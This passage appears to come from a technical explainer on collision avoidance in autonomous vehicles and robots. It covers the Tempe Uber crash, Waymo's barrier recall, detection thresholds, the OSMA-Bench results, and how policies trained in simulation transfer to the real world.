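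Designers can also build caution into the map itself. Suppose the cost of crossing a patch of tall grass is always 3 points, while a patch with a traffic cone has an estimated 90% chance of costing 1 point and a 10% chance of costing 21. Both average 3 points. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, averages only the worst outcomes. For the worst 10%, it gives 3 points for the grass and 21 for the cone. In *TravSUITE* (2026), an earlier kind of learned cost map did not separate cones well enough from the tall vegetation beside them. A version with CVaR gave the cones a high enough cost that the vehicle steered around them, into the grass.

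### The 2018 crash in Tempe

A vehicle can detect an obstacle in time to avoid it and still hit it because of how it classifies the obstacle. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the car's records.

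The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away. At about 20 m/s, the car needed roughly 28 m to stop at the software's braking limit of 7 m/s². It had plenty of room to stop, but the software had to predict that she would enter the car's lane.

To make such predictions, the software sorted each object into one of four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other") and combined the object's previous positions with a typical goal for its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane would normally continue along that lane, while an object classed as "other" had no goal and was treated as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. It could not calculate a speed from the single position that remained, so its new prediction started with the object standing still.

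| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
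| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classed her as a pedestrian, and even the right class might not have been enough. It did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only while it continued to class them as a pedestrian.

The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m away and needed about 27 m to stop, even if the brakes reached their limit at once. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the system was meant to check the hazard while the human operator could take over. When the delay ended, the software could no longer prevent the collision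 within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit her.

The car could have avoided her without classifying her correctly, because her successive positions would have shown something moving steadily towards its lane. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. It also let the software predict that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, and removed the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The simulation tested the changes together on a crash the engineers already knew about, so it cannot show how much each change contributed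 or how the software would handle other unusual crossings.

Plaut cites the crash as an example of a system failing to generalise to new conditions. The NTSB's account points more to a design assumption, since Uber's test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians. Perception was only part of the explanation. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

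### Gates and chains

Waymo's cars had trouble with barriers that are largely gaps. In May 2024 the American regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. *Unexpected ADS behavior* (NHTSA, 2024) describes the incidents as including collisions with gates and chains. In a later letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2*, NHTSA noted that several of the collisions involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid.

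Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. The recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (NHTSA, 2025), covers 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. None caused injuries. The filing attributes the collisions to how the system detected or responded to the barriers, but does not give the number of collisions for each cause.

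A lidar can miss a thin object because its beams spread apart with distance. If the beams are 0.2° apart vertically, neighbouring beams are about 10 cm apart at 30 m, and a taut, level chain 1 cm thick lies between two of them about nine times in ten. The posts at either end are easy to detect, but without the chain they look like the sides of an open entrance. A person who sees two posts at the entrance to a car park may look for a chain between them. A car may also detect a gate and still drive into it, much as the robotaxi in Phoenix did with the pole.

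Waymo released the corrected software on 7 November 2024 and had installed it across the fleet by 26 December, more than four months before the formal recall. According to the filing, the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but the filing doesn't include collision rates from before or after the update. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, while Waymo was still installing the update. NHTSA later closed its investigation without further action, as *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* reports.

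### Missed obstacles and needless stops

A car that stopped for anything resembling a chain would hit fewer chains, but needless stops can also hurt people. NHTSA opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Zoox after two of its vehicles braked suddenly and unexpectedly. Each time, a motorcyclist hit the vehicle from behind and suffered minor injuries.

An illustrative calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each kilometre of road contains one real obstruction and 1,000 harmless things that could resemble one, such as shadows, leaves and plastic bags. The detector gives each a score, and the vehicle stops if the score is above a threshold. At a low threshold, the detector flags 99% of real obstructions and 1% of harmless things:

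false stops = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 per km

missed obstructions = 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 per km, or one per 100 km.

A stricter threshold flags 90% of real obstructions and 0.1% of harmless things:

false stops = 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 per km

missed obstructions = 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per km, or one per 10 km.

The stricter threshold prevents nine false stops per kilometre at the price of 0.09 more misses, which is 100 false stops for every extra miss. It is therefore the better choice only if a miss does less harm than 100 needless stops. That may be true of a slow robot among cardboard boxes, but it is hard to defend for a car among children. More generally, if p is the probability that the obstruction is real, the vehicle should stop when

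p × (harm from a miss) > (1 − p) × (harm from a needless stop).

If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a needless stop, the vehicle should stop whenever the probability p of a real obstacle is above 1/101, or about 1%. At the low threshold in the example, only about one stop in eleven is for something real, so most stops will look like mistakes and it will be tempting to suppress the alarms.

Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the vehicle stops only if the detector flags the same thing twice at the low threshold, and the errors in the two readings are independent. It then stops for 0.99² = 98% of real obstructions and 0.01² = 0.01% of harmless things. That gives one false stop every 10 km and one miss every 50 km, both less frequent than with the stricter threshold. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though, since a pane of glass that is missing from one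 lidar scan will probably be missing from the next. The vehicle also keeps moving while it waits for another reading. In Tempe, Uber's car moved almost 19 m closer to the pedestrian during its one-second delay.

### How close to pass

A vehicle that has identified an obstacle still has to decide how much room to leave and how fast to pass. In January 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica had been driving cautiously enough for the place and time.

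Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, tested this kind of caution in simulated kitchens. In each of the 625 scenarios in their benchmark, OSMA-Bench, a robot has to reach a destination such as the sink or the coffee machine while passing one of 18 obstacles. Six are living (for example, a baby or a dog), six are fragile (for example, a vase or a glass of wine) and six are robust (for example, a rubbish bin or a cushion). The kitchen, the route and the obstacle's position stay the same while the obstacle changes, so a robot that passes a baby and a bin in exactly the same way is ignoring what they are.

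The researchers expected the most caution around living obstacles and the least around robust ones. They measured how close the robot came to the obstacle, along with its speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). They divided the last three by the distance to the obstacle, because a given speed is riskier at close range, and recorded the average and the maximum of each within 1.25 m. This gives seven measures in total. For each measure, they averaged the results for each group of obstacles on a given route and compared the groups in pairs:

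score = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / 3.

Suppose a robot leaves 30 cm around robust obstacles, 50 cm around fragile ones and 45 cm around living ones. Two pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so the score is 1/3. The *Semantic Sensitivity Index* is the average of this score over all routes and measures, with an adjustment for ties. It is 1 for a robot that always follows the expected order, −1 for one that always reverses it, and about 0 for one that ignores what the obstacle is. The index depends only on the order of the distances, so leaving an extra centimetre around a baby can raise it as much as leaving an extra metre.

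Bae and colleagues tested four vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into robot actions. They also tested eight vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, using two methods to turn those answers into movement.

| How the model controls the robot | Successful runs without a collision | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs actions directly | 40.6–57.8% | −0.595 to −0.262 |
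| Picks the next point on an image (PIVOT) | 77.8–89.5% | −0.140 to 0.132 |
| Writes a program that sets clearance and speed (VoxPoser) | 94.9–99.5% | 0.169 to 0.493 |

The negative scores in the top row are weak evidence that these models are *less* careful around living things. The index uses only scenarios that every model in the group completed without a collision, which left 6 of the 35 combinations of kitchen and route. Across all scenarios, the four models scored between −0.054 and −0.023, which is close to indifference. The collision figures are also not a fair comparison between the groups, because the models that wrote programs received a view from above and a description of the objects, while those that produced actions directly had only the robot's own cameras.

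On average, every model passed closer to living obstacles than to fragile ones. For the models that wrote programs, the difference was 4 to 11 cm. Size may explain part of this, because a person leaves less room to pass than a wine glass does, even though the researchers measured distance from surface to surface.

The test was also limited to stationary obstacles and did not use a physical robot. The researchers chose compact models with downloadable weights, most with 4 to 12 billion parameters and the largest with 35 billion, because these are more practical to run on a robot. The results therefore do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would perform, and the benchmark does not yet cover conventional planners or policies trained by reinforcement learning.

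Telling the robot to be careful did not help much. With one of the models that output actions directly, the researchers tried naming the obstacle ("avoid the baby") and adding instructions such as "slow down and keep distance". Given only the bare task, the model reached the goal without a collision in 38.7% of runs. None of the safety prompts raised that share, and the instruction to slow down lowered it to 34.7%. The models still contained some of the relevant knowledge. When the researchers queried the vision-language part of another model, GR00T N1.5, on its own, the clearances and speeds it suggested scored 0.573 on a version of the index for chosen values.

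Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models that wrote programs, showed a similar gap. When asked only for a clearance and a speed, it scored 0.98, almost perfect agreement with the expected order. When it had to choose the same values while writing the program, the score fell to 0.45, and the robot's movement scored 0.38. Safety prompts raised the movement score to 0.51 at best.

Bae and colleagues then had the model write the program without numbers and choose the values in a separate query. The values now scored 0.97, but the movement score barely changed, at 0.39, because two settings conflicted. A program might keep the robot 50 cm away from a baby and tell it to slow down within 30 cm. Since the robot never came that close, it never slowed down. This happened in every scenario, both with the original method and with the separate query.

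In a three-step version, the model first chose the clearance, then chose a speed and a slow zone to suit it, and then wrote the program. The slow zone now extended far enough to matter in 59% of scenarios, and the movement score rose to 0.58. Part of the gain may have come from the researchers also raising the maximum allowed radius of the slow zone from 80 cm to 200 cm.

The extra caution lowered collision-free success from 98.6% with the original method to 95.7%. When the researchers changed only the kitchen's colours, materials and textures, the three-step version failed in 24 scenarios where it had previously succeeded, and succeeded in 9 where it had previously failed. All 24 new failures involved a child, a baby, a dog or a cat. In those scenarios the average slow zone grew from 106 cm to 130 cm, and in 15 of them the robot touched nothing but ran out of time before it reached its goal.

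## How simulated training differs from the real world

Besides making crashes harmless, a simulator can detect and penalise many contacts that a real robot has no sensor for. A simulator is also faster. Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021) estimated in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* that a small indoor robot would need 836 hours to record 585,000 movements, or about five seconds each. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) trained navigation policies for the same type of robot in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, using 500 million simulated steps for each policy. At five seconds per step, a real robot would have needed about 80 years of non-stop driving to train one policy.

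Simulators are fast partly because they leave out details such as wear, draining batteries and the small random errors in a real robot's movements. Aljalbout and colleagues trace the reality gap to dynamics, sensing, actuation (how motors and brakes turn commands into movement) and system design. A mismatch in any of these can lead to a collision.

### Four sources of mismatch

**Dynamics.** To save computing time, simulators often replace detailed shapes with simple ones, such as boxes and spheres. Suppose a simulator represents a parked bicycle as a box around its frame, and a policy learns to pass 5 cm from the box. On the street, the robot will hit a handlebar that sticks out 20 cm past the frame. Simulators also check for contact only at intervals. With 20 checks per second, a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s moves 7.5 cm between checks, so the simulator may miss a brief scrape against a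 corner. Other errors in dynamics include wrong friction values and simulated people who move too simply, like the pedestrians who gave way too readily in the crowd simulations described earlier.

Many simulators calculate depth readings directly from the 3D model of the scene, so a simulated pane of glass can return as clear a reading as a brick wall. Real depth cameras often miss glass. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026), a four-legged Spot robot looked for objects such as fridges and backpacks on a university floor. In two of the 66 trials, an operator had to stop the robot as it tried to walk through a glass wall that its depth camera had not detected.

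The robot, Spot, found its target in 45.5% of trials, compared with 53.9% in earlier simulated tests of the same search method. Glass explains only a small part of that difference. The simulated tests took place in other buildings with fewer types of object, and the simulated camera could measure depth up to 5 m, while the real one was usable only up to 3 m. Spot also entered an off-limits area in five trials.

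In most simulators, motors carry out commands instantly. *DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties* (Zaim, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained in such a simulator to steer a 100 kg robot to a given position and heading. The policy succeeded in every test in that simulator but in only 45% of tests in a second simulator with more realistic motors. A policy trained after limits on steering acceleration were added to the first simulator succeeded in 92% of tests in the second, which suggests that the missing limits had caused most of the failures. The task had no obstacles, but a robot that stops in the wrong place may hit something nearby.

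A similar error probably did cause collisions in *Collision avoidance from monocular vision trained with novel view synthesis* (2025). The policy avoided the obstacles in every simulated run but in only 60% of runs on the real robot. In the failures, the robot turned far enough for the obstacle to leave the camera's view but not far enough for its body to get past. This suggests the real robot turned more slowly than the simulated one.

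**System design** includes the reward and the software, communications and safety mechanisms around the policy. In simulation, a robot that scrapes a bollard can immediately lose 200 points. On the street, a robot without contact sensors on its sides does not record the scrape. If it continues to learn there, it receives the same reward for scraping the bollard as for missing it, and may cut the corner more closely next time. A policy that has finished training no longer uses the reward, so this mismatch cannot change its behaviour. Aljalbout and colleagues are more concerned about controllers that use a predicted reward to choose actions during operation.

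### A braking example

Delay is easy to get wrong in a simulator. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that many simulators pause the physics until the policy has chosen its action, whereas a real robot keeps moving while it processes images and sends commands.

Take the late-braking policy from the first section, which brakes 1.2 m from an obstacle and stops with 0.15 m to spare in simulation. Suppose the real robot, also travelling at 1.5 m/s, has a delay of 0.5 s instead of 0.2 s and brakes at 1.0 m/s² instead of 1.5 m/s²:

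stopping distance = 1.5 × 0.5 + 1.5²/(2 × 1.0) = 0.75 + 1.125 = 1.875 m.

After the delay, 0.45 m remains. The robot brakes over that distance and hits the obstacle at

√(1.5² − 2 × 1.0 × 0.45) = √1.35 ≈ 1.16 m/s.

It still has 60% of its original kinetic energy. Either error would have caused a collision without the other:

| Conditions | Delay | Braking | Stopping distance | Result of braking at 1.2 m |
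|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.2 s | 1.5 m/s² | 1.05 m | Stops with 0.15 m to spare |
| Longer delay only | 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s² | 1.5 m | Hits at 0.95 m/s |
| Weaker brakes only | 0.2 s | 1.0 m/s² | 1.425 m | Hits at 0.67 m/s |
| Real robot | 0.5 s | 1.0 m/s² | 1.875 m | Hits at 1.16 m/s |

A much smaller error would also use up the margin. If a policy that runs ten times per second misses one update, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 0.15 m in the tenth of a second it loses.

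### Why training finds the simulator's errors

The robot's small margin is a predictable result of training. If the reward deducts points for time, the policy scores higher the later it brakes, as long as it stops before the obstacle. Training therefore pushes the braking point towards 1.05 m, the last safe point in the simulator. A policy that braked at 2 m would stop the real robot safely, with 0.125 m to spare, but would score lower in simulation.

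Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score also favours policies that the simulator overrates. Suppose two policies would each score 50 in the real world, and the simulator's error adds or subtracts 10 points for each of them, independently and with equal probability. Each policy's simulated score is right on average. But at least one of them gets 60 three times out of four, so the higher of the two scores averages

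0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55.

With ten such policies, the best simulated score averages almost 60. Training compares far more than ten.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect *simulation optimisation bias*. They consider a designer who does not know physical values such as friction exactly and trains on a random sample of plausible ones. If Ĵ(π) is a policy's average score over the sample, then

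E [ max Ĵ(π) ] ≥ max E [ Ĵ(π) ].

The winning policy's expected score in simulation is higher than the best score that any policy could really achieve on average over all plausible physical values. The simulated score is therefore too optimistic on average, even if the errors in the physical values cancel out. Sampling more values reduces this bias. The result assumes that the real values come from the same range as the sampled ones, so it does not cover effects that the simulator omits.

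A simulator can be accurate on average and still produce a dangerous policy, as the frosted-glass example in the first section showed. Dann, Mansour and Mohri point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) that if a single error in the simulator earns points, the policy can learn to trigger it repeatedly. They propose judging a simulator by the largest gap between simulated and real scores that any policy could produce.

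### Nine navigation models in a room and its replica

Kadian and colleagues found an error of this kind when they tested how well simulated results predict real ones. They placed tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 m by 10 m laboratory in three arrangements, scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. They then ran a small wheeled robot on five routes per arrangement, both in the room and in the simulator.

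The researchers tested nine navigation models, which combined three kinds of input (colour images, depth readings, and depth estimated from colour images) with three training setups. All nine had trained in scans of 72 other buildings. Each model attempted each route three times, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs in Habitat took less than a minute.

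A run counted as a success if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal in no more than 200 steps. The robot could collide up to 40 times on the way, so a high success rate does not show that it avoided objects.

To compare the two sets of results, Kadian and colleagues used what they call the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*. If xᵢ is the success rate of model i in simulation, yᵢ is its success rate in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models, then

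r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ).

This is the Pearson correlation. It is 1 if the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) lie exactly on a rising straight line, and close to 0 if simulated success has no linear relationship with real success.

With settings based on a 2019 navigation competition, the coefficient for success was 0.18. Eight of the nine models succeeded in nearly every simulated run, but their real success rates varied widely. The researchers also used a route score, which gives less credit for successful runs that took a longer path than necessary. Its coefficient was 0.603, and simulation put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

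One cause was that simulated robots in Habitat slid along walls when they hit them instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games work this way because it makes movement smoother for human players. The models learned to slide along walls to get around corners. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line from start to finish, which could pass through the wall and make the route look shorter than any possible one. The real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact.

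One model trained on colour images with sliding switched on had a route score of 0.80 in the replica. With sliding switched off, its score fell to 0.64, close to its real score of 0.61. Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but the three models trained with sliding had a higher average real route score (0.61) than the six trained without it (0.55). The two groups also trained with different amounts of random movement error, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sliding. It suggests, however, that sliding distorted the simulated scores more than it harmed the real driving.

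The researchers then retuned the simulator without retraining the models. They tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random movement error. The best predictions came with no sliding and no movement error. With these settings, the coefficient rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine to five. The benefit of leaving out movement error is surprising, since real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their error model, based on measurements of this type of robot, may not have matched conditions in the laboratory.

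The 0.844 coefficient is probably too high, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine models and the same room that produced it. With only nine models, both coefficients are also imprecise. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.97 for 0.844, and −0.55 to 0.75 for 0.18. The discovery of sliding is firmer evidence than either number, because sliding is a specific mechanism that researchers can switch off and test.

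### What a high correlation does not guarantee

Simulated success rates can correlate perfectly with real ones and still be far too high. If three policies succeed in 90%, 92% and 94% of simulated runs and in 50%, 52% and 54% of real ones, the correlation coefficient is 1, although every simulated rate is 40 percentage points too high. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical robots in simulation, also reports the average difference between simulated and real success rates, which would reveal this error.

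A coefficient can also be high when some policies are ranked wrongly, especially those with similar scores. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore adds a measure that penalises wrong rankings more heavily when the policies differ more in the real world.

The correlation between simulated and real results may also differ from one kind of test to another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on a real robot arm. In one simulator, the correlation coefficient was 0.987 when the researchers reworded the instructions but 0.241 when they changed visual conditions such as lighting and blur. Testing only reworded instructions would therefore have made that simulator seem more reliable than it was. However, each coefficient is based on only five models.

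For collision avoidance, what the score measures matters most. Kadian and colleagues tuned their simulator to predict whether the robot reached its goal and how direct its route was. A simulator can predict both well and still be wrong about how often the robot hits things.

### The simulation lemma

A theoretical result called the *simulation lemma* puts an upper limit on the performance gap. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 per step:

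| J_sim(π) − J_real(π) | ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

Here ε_R is the simulator's largest error in the expected reward for a step. ε_T is the largest sum, for any starting state and policy, of the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of each possible next state, and it can range from 0 to 2. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the policy. It is squared in the last term because an error can occur at any step and then affect all the rewards that follow.

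With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the highest possible return is 100. Suppose the simulator gets every reward right but assigns 1% of the probability to the wrong next states. The excess in some states and the shortfall in others each add up to 0.01, so ε_T = 0.02 and

limit = 0.99 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.01²) = 99.

The lemma guarantees only that the simulated and real returns differ by no more than 99 points on a scale of 100. If the error doubles, the limit rises to 198, more than the largest possible difference.

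Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof keeps adding new errors at every step, until they total more than 100% of the probability. Their improved version avoids this:

| J_sim(π) − J_real(π) | ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

For the same simulator, the limit is now 100 − 50.25 = 49.75. It cannot be lowered without further assumptions, because some simulators are wrong by that much. For example, a simulator might give a robot 1 point at every step but leave out the real robot's 1% chance per step of a crash that ends all further reward. The simulated return would then be almost twice the real one.

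Even the improved limit is nearly useless for the braking example. The simulated and real robots slow down at different rates, so they never reach exactly the same state after a braking step. The probabilities therefore do not overlap, so ε_T takes its maximum value of 2 and the limit is 99. An error of a millimetre would give the same limit as an error of a metre. The policy that brakes at 2 m stops safely in both worlds, but the lemma gives it the same limit as the one that crashes. Dann and colleagues suggest that measures which account for the distance between outcomes are often preferable for continuous movement. The lemma also assumes that the policy receives the full state, so it does not cover a pane of glass that the sensors miss.

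### Drones that collided outside the simulator

The size of the gap can depend on the training objective, even with the same simulator and machine. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, used two methods to train policies for racing small drones. One policy trained alone and earned points for progress towards the next gate. The other raced an opponent and earned points mainly for passing gates and finishing laps, with more for doing so first. Both trained in the same simulator with the same random variations, and neither trained further before flying real drones.

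Neither policy collided with anything in the simulated half of the comparison, although the progress policy had crashed once in 50 other simulated runs on the harder of the two tracks. Both had collisions in the real world, but the competitive policy had substantially fewer, a difference that could not have been predicted from their simulated collision rates. On the simpler track, the competitive policy's average speed also changed less between simulation and reality, by 0.43 m/s compared with 0.76 m/s for the progress policy.

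External cameras tracked the drones more than 100 times per second, so errors in the drones' own vision cannot explain the collisions. The remaining possible causes are differences between simulation and the real world in flight physics, motors, delays and the other drone's behaviour. The researchers suspect that racing an opponent exposed the competitive policy to a wider range of difficult situations, but they did not test this. They held only three real races for each track layout.

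Competitive training did not prepare the policy for every opponent. In three real races, it faced a drone whose own training had transferred badly to the real world and which flew unlike any opponent the policy had trained against. The policy crashed in all three races, twice while clearly in the lead.

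## Preparing a simulation-trained policy for real conditions

The late-braking robot hits its obstacle because the simulator modeled its delay and brakes incorrectly. Its designers can prevent this by keeping the faulty parts of the simulator away from the policy, training the policy under many delays and brakes, measuring the real ones, or letting the robot estimate them as it drives. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish remedies that shrink the reality gap from those that leave it in place but help the policy cope. Real systems usually combine several remedies, so it is often hard to say which one prevented a collision.

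### Choosing what the policy sees and controls

A simulator error can mislead a policy only if it affects what the policy observes or the results of its actions. Colour images are hard to simulate realistically, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that depth readings usually carry over better to the real world. A designer can go further and put separate software between the camera and the policy, and between the policy and the wheels. Researchers call such a system *modular*, in contrast to an *end-to-end* policy, which is a single network that turns sensor readings into movement commands.

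*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs in six homes that were new to the robot. A small wheeled robot had to find an object such as a bed or a potted plant and stop within 1 m of it. The modular system recognised objects in the camera image, marked them on a map seen from above, and used a learned policy to choose where on the map to search next. A conventional planner then worked out the route. Each system made 60 attempts, ten in each home.

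The modular system succeeded in 81% of simulated attempts and 90% of real ones. The end-to-end policy's success rate fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in the homes. A third system, which had no learned search policy and always explored the nearest unknown area, succeeded in 78% of simulated attempts and 80% of real ones.

The end-to-end figures come from two different versions of the policy, however. The researchers had first tried four versions in one of the homes and in a simulated copy of it, with ten attempts each:

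| Camera settings in training | Images used to train object recognition | Training method | Success in simulated copy | Success in real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation benchmark's | Simulated | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% |
| Robot's own | Simulated | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 70% | 0% |
| Robot's own | Real | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60% | 10% |
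| Robot's own | Real | Imitation only | 50% | 30% |

The 77% is the score of the version in the top row, which never succeeded in the real home. The version later tested in all six homes is in the bottom row, and it scored 48% on the same simulated benchmark. The drop for the same version is therefore from 48% to 23%, which is still large. Ten attempts per version give only a rough ranking, but choosing by simulated score would have meant picking the policy that did worst in the real home.

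These results mainly show how well the robot could find things. An attempt could include up to 20 collisions and still count as a success, and the robot used a lidar to help it avoid obstacles. Dividing the work between modules also does not correct a bad sensor reading. Most of the modular system's remaining failures came from the depth camera, which could give wrong readings because of reflections in mirrors and televisions.

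The designer also has to choose what the policy controls. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies for four-legged robots in two kinds of simulation. The detailed kind calculated the forces on the legs 240 times per second. The simple kind did not simulate leg movement. Once per second, the policy chose a speed and direction, and the simulator moved the robot directly to the resulting position, or left it in place if something was in the way.

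The researchers then tested the policies on a real Spot robot in an office lobby, with 15 runs for each type of training. Policies trained in the simple simulation reached the goal every time. Those trained in the detailed simulation reached it in 40% or 67% of runs, depending on the simulator. The researchers counted a collision whenever Spot came within 20 cm of an obstacle, and Spot's built-in collision avoidance stepped in at 10 cm. A policy trained in the simple version of Habitat averaged 3.1 collisions per run. One trained in the detailed version averaged 41.2, because it often got stuck beside furniture.

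Truong and colleagues give two reasons: the policies trained in the detailed simulation had adapted to the quirks of the simulated legs, and they had less training. In one comparison, the simple simulation produced 500 million steps of experience in three days, while the detailed one produced 50 million in seven. The real-world tests do not separate these two effects.

Leaving the legs out of the simulation worked because Spot comes with a good controller that turns speed commands into steps, and because Spot was slow. A simulator that moves the robot instantly leaves out stopping distance. At Spot's limit of 0.5 m/s, a robot with the delay and brakes of the reference delivery robot would need only 0.18 m to stop, so the omission does little harm. At 1.5 m/s, the same robot would need 1.05 m.

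More recent work weakens the case against end-to-end policies. In *ONE PHASE IS ENOUGH*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) took an image network already trained on a very large collection of natural images and froze it, so that simulated images could not alter it. They then used reinforcement learning to train only the part that chooses actions. They compared this with a common two-phase method, in which a teacher policy learns from the simulator's exact object positions and an image-based student then copies it.

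The direct method succeeded in 77% of real attempts at pushing a T-shaped block into place and 67% at inserting a peg into a hole. The two-phase method succeeded in 30% and 23%, although the two methods had been within six percentage points of each other in simulation. Both picked up a cube every time. The choice of image network also had a large effect. With two other image networks, success at the peg task was about 73% in simulation but 3% and 10% on the real arm.

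Each of these percentages comes from 30 attempts by the best of three trained policies. The tasks were for a robot arm, and the comparison did not include a modular system. The results show that a policy can transfer well from simulation even when it relies on images, but they do not show that an end-to-end policy would now beat a modular one in a home. There is also some evidence from navigation. Amano and Azumi (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility*, trained a policy for an electric wheelchair using only colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. The wheelchair steered around a cardboard box in every real trial, but it travelled at no more than 0.3 m/s in a corridor that the researchers had copied in the simulator.

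### Randomising the simulator

*Domain randomisation* changes the simulator from run to run, so that the policy cannot rely on any one set of conditions. Let ξ stand for one such set, such as a delay of 0.3 s, brakes of 1.2 m/s² and dim light, and let J(π, ξ) be the policy's expected return under it. The usual objective is the average case:

maximise over π: E [ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from a distribution p that the designer chooses.

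The alternative is the worst case:

maximise over π: min J(π, ξ) over every ξ in the permitted range.

A policy with the best average reward can still be dangerous in rare conditions. Suppose 1% of simulated runs have wet leaves, and a policy that brakes late hits the wall in all of them. Under the reward from the first section, the robot loses 2,200 points for each crash, which lowers the average by 22 points per run. If braking earlier would lose more than 22 points per run through delay, maximising average reward favours the policy that crashes.

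The worst-case objective would favour braking earlier, but it gives full weight to any condition in the range, however unlikely. If the designer mistakenly includes a robot with no brakes, the best policy may be to stay parked. Finding the worst case also requires a search. In one approach that Aljalbout and colleagues describe, a second learner applies disturbances to try to make the first one fail.

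Some objectives lie in between. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, combine the safety costs c₁ to cₙ of many moments or flights using

C = (1/κ) log [ (1/n) Σ exp(κ cᵢ) ].

If nine flights each have a cost of 0 and a tenth has a cost of 1, the average is 0.1 and the maximum is 1. C is 0.16, close to the average, when κ = 1, and 0.88, close to the maximum, when κ = 20. The designer can therefore use κ to set how much one bad flight affects C. Tan and colleagues used κ = 20 across the moments within a flight and κ = 5 across flights.

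### CAD2RL

One of the earliest uses of randomisation was to teach a drone to avoid collisions. In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a policy without any real images, and it flew a drone through real buildings using a single colour camera.

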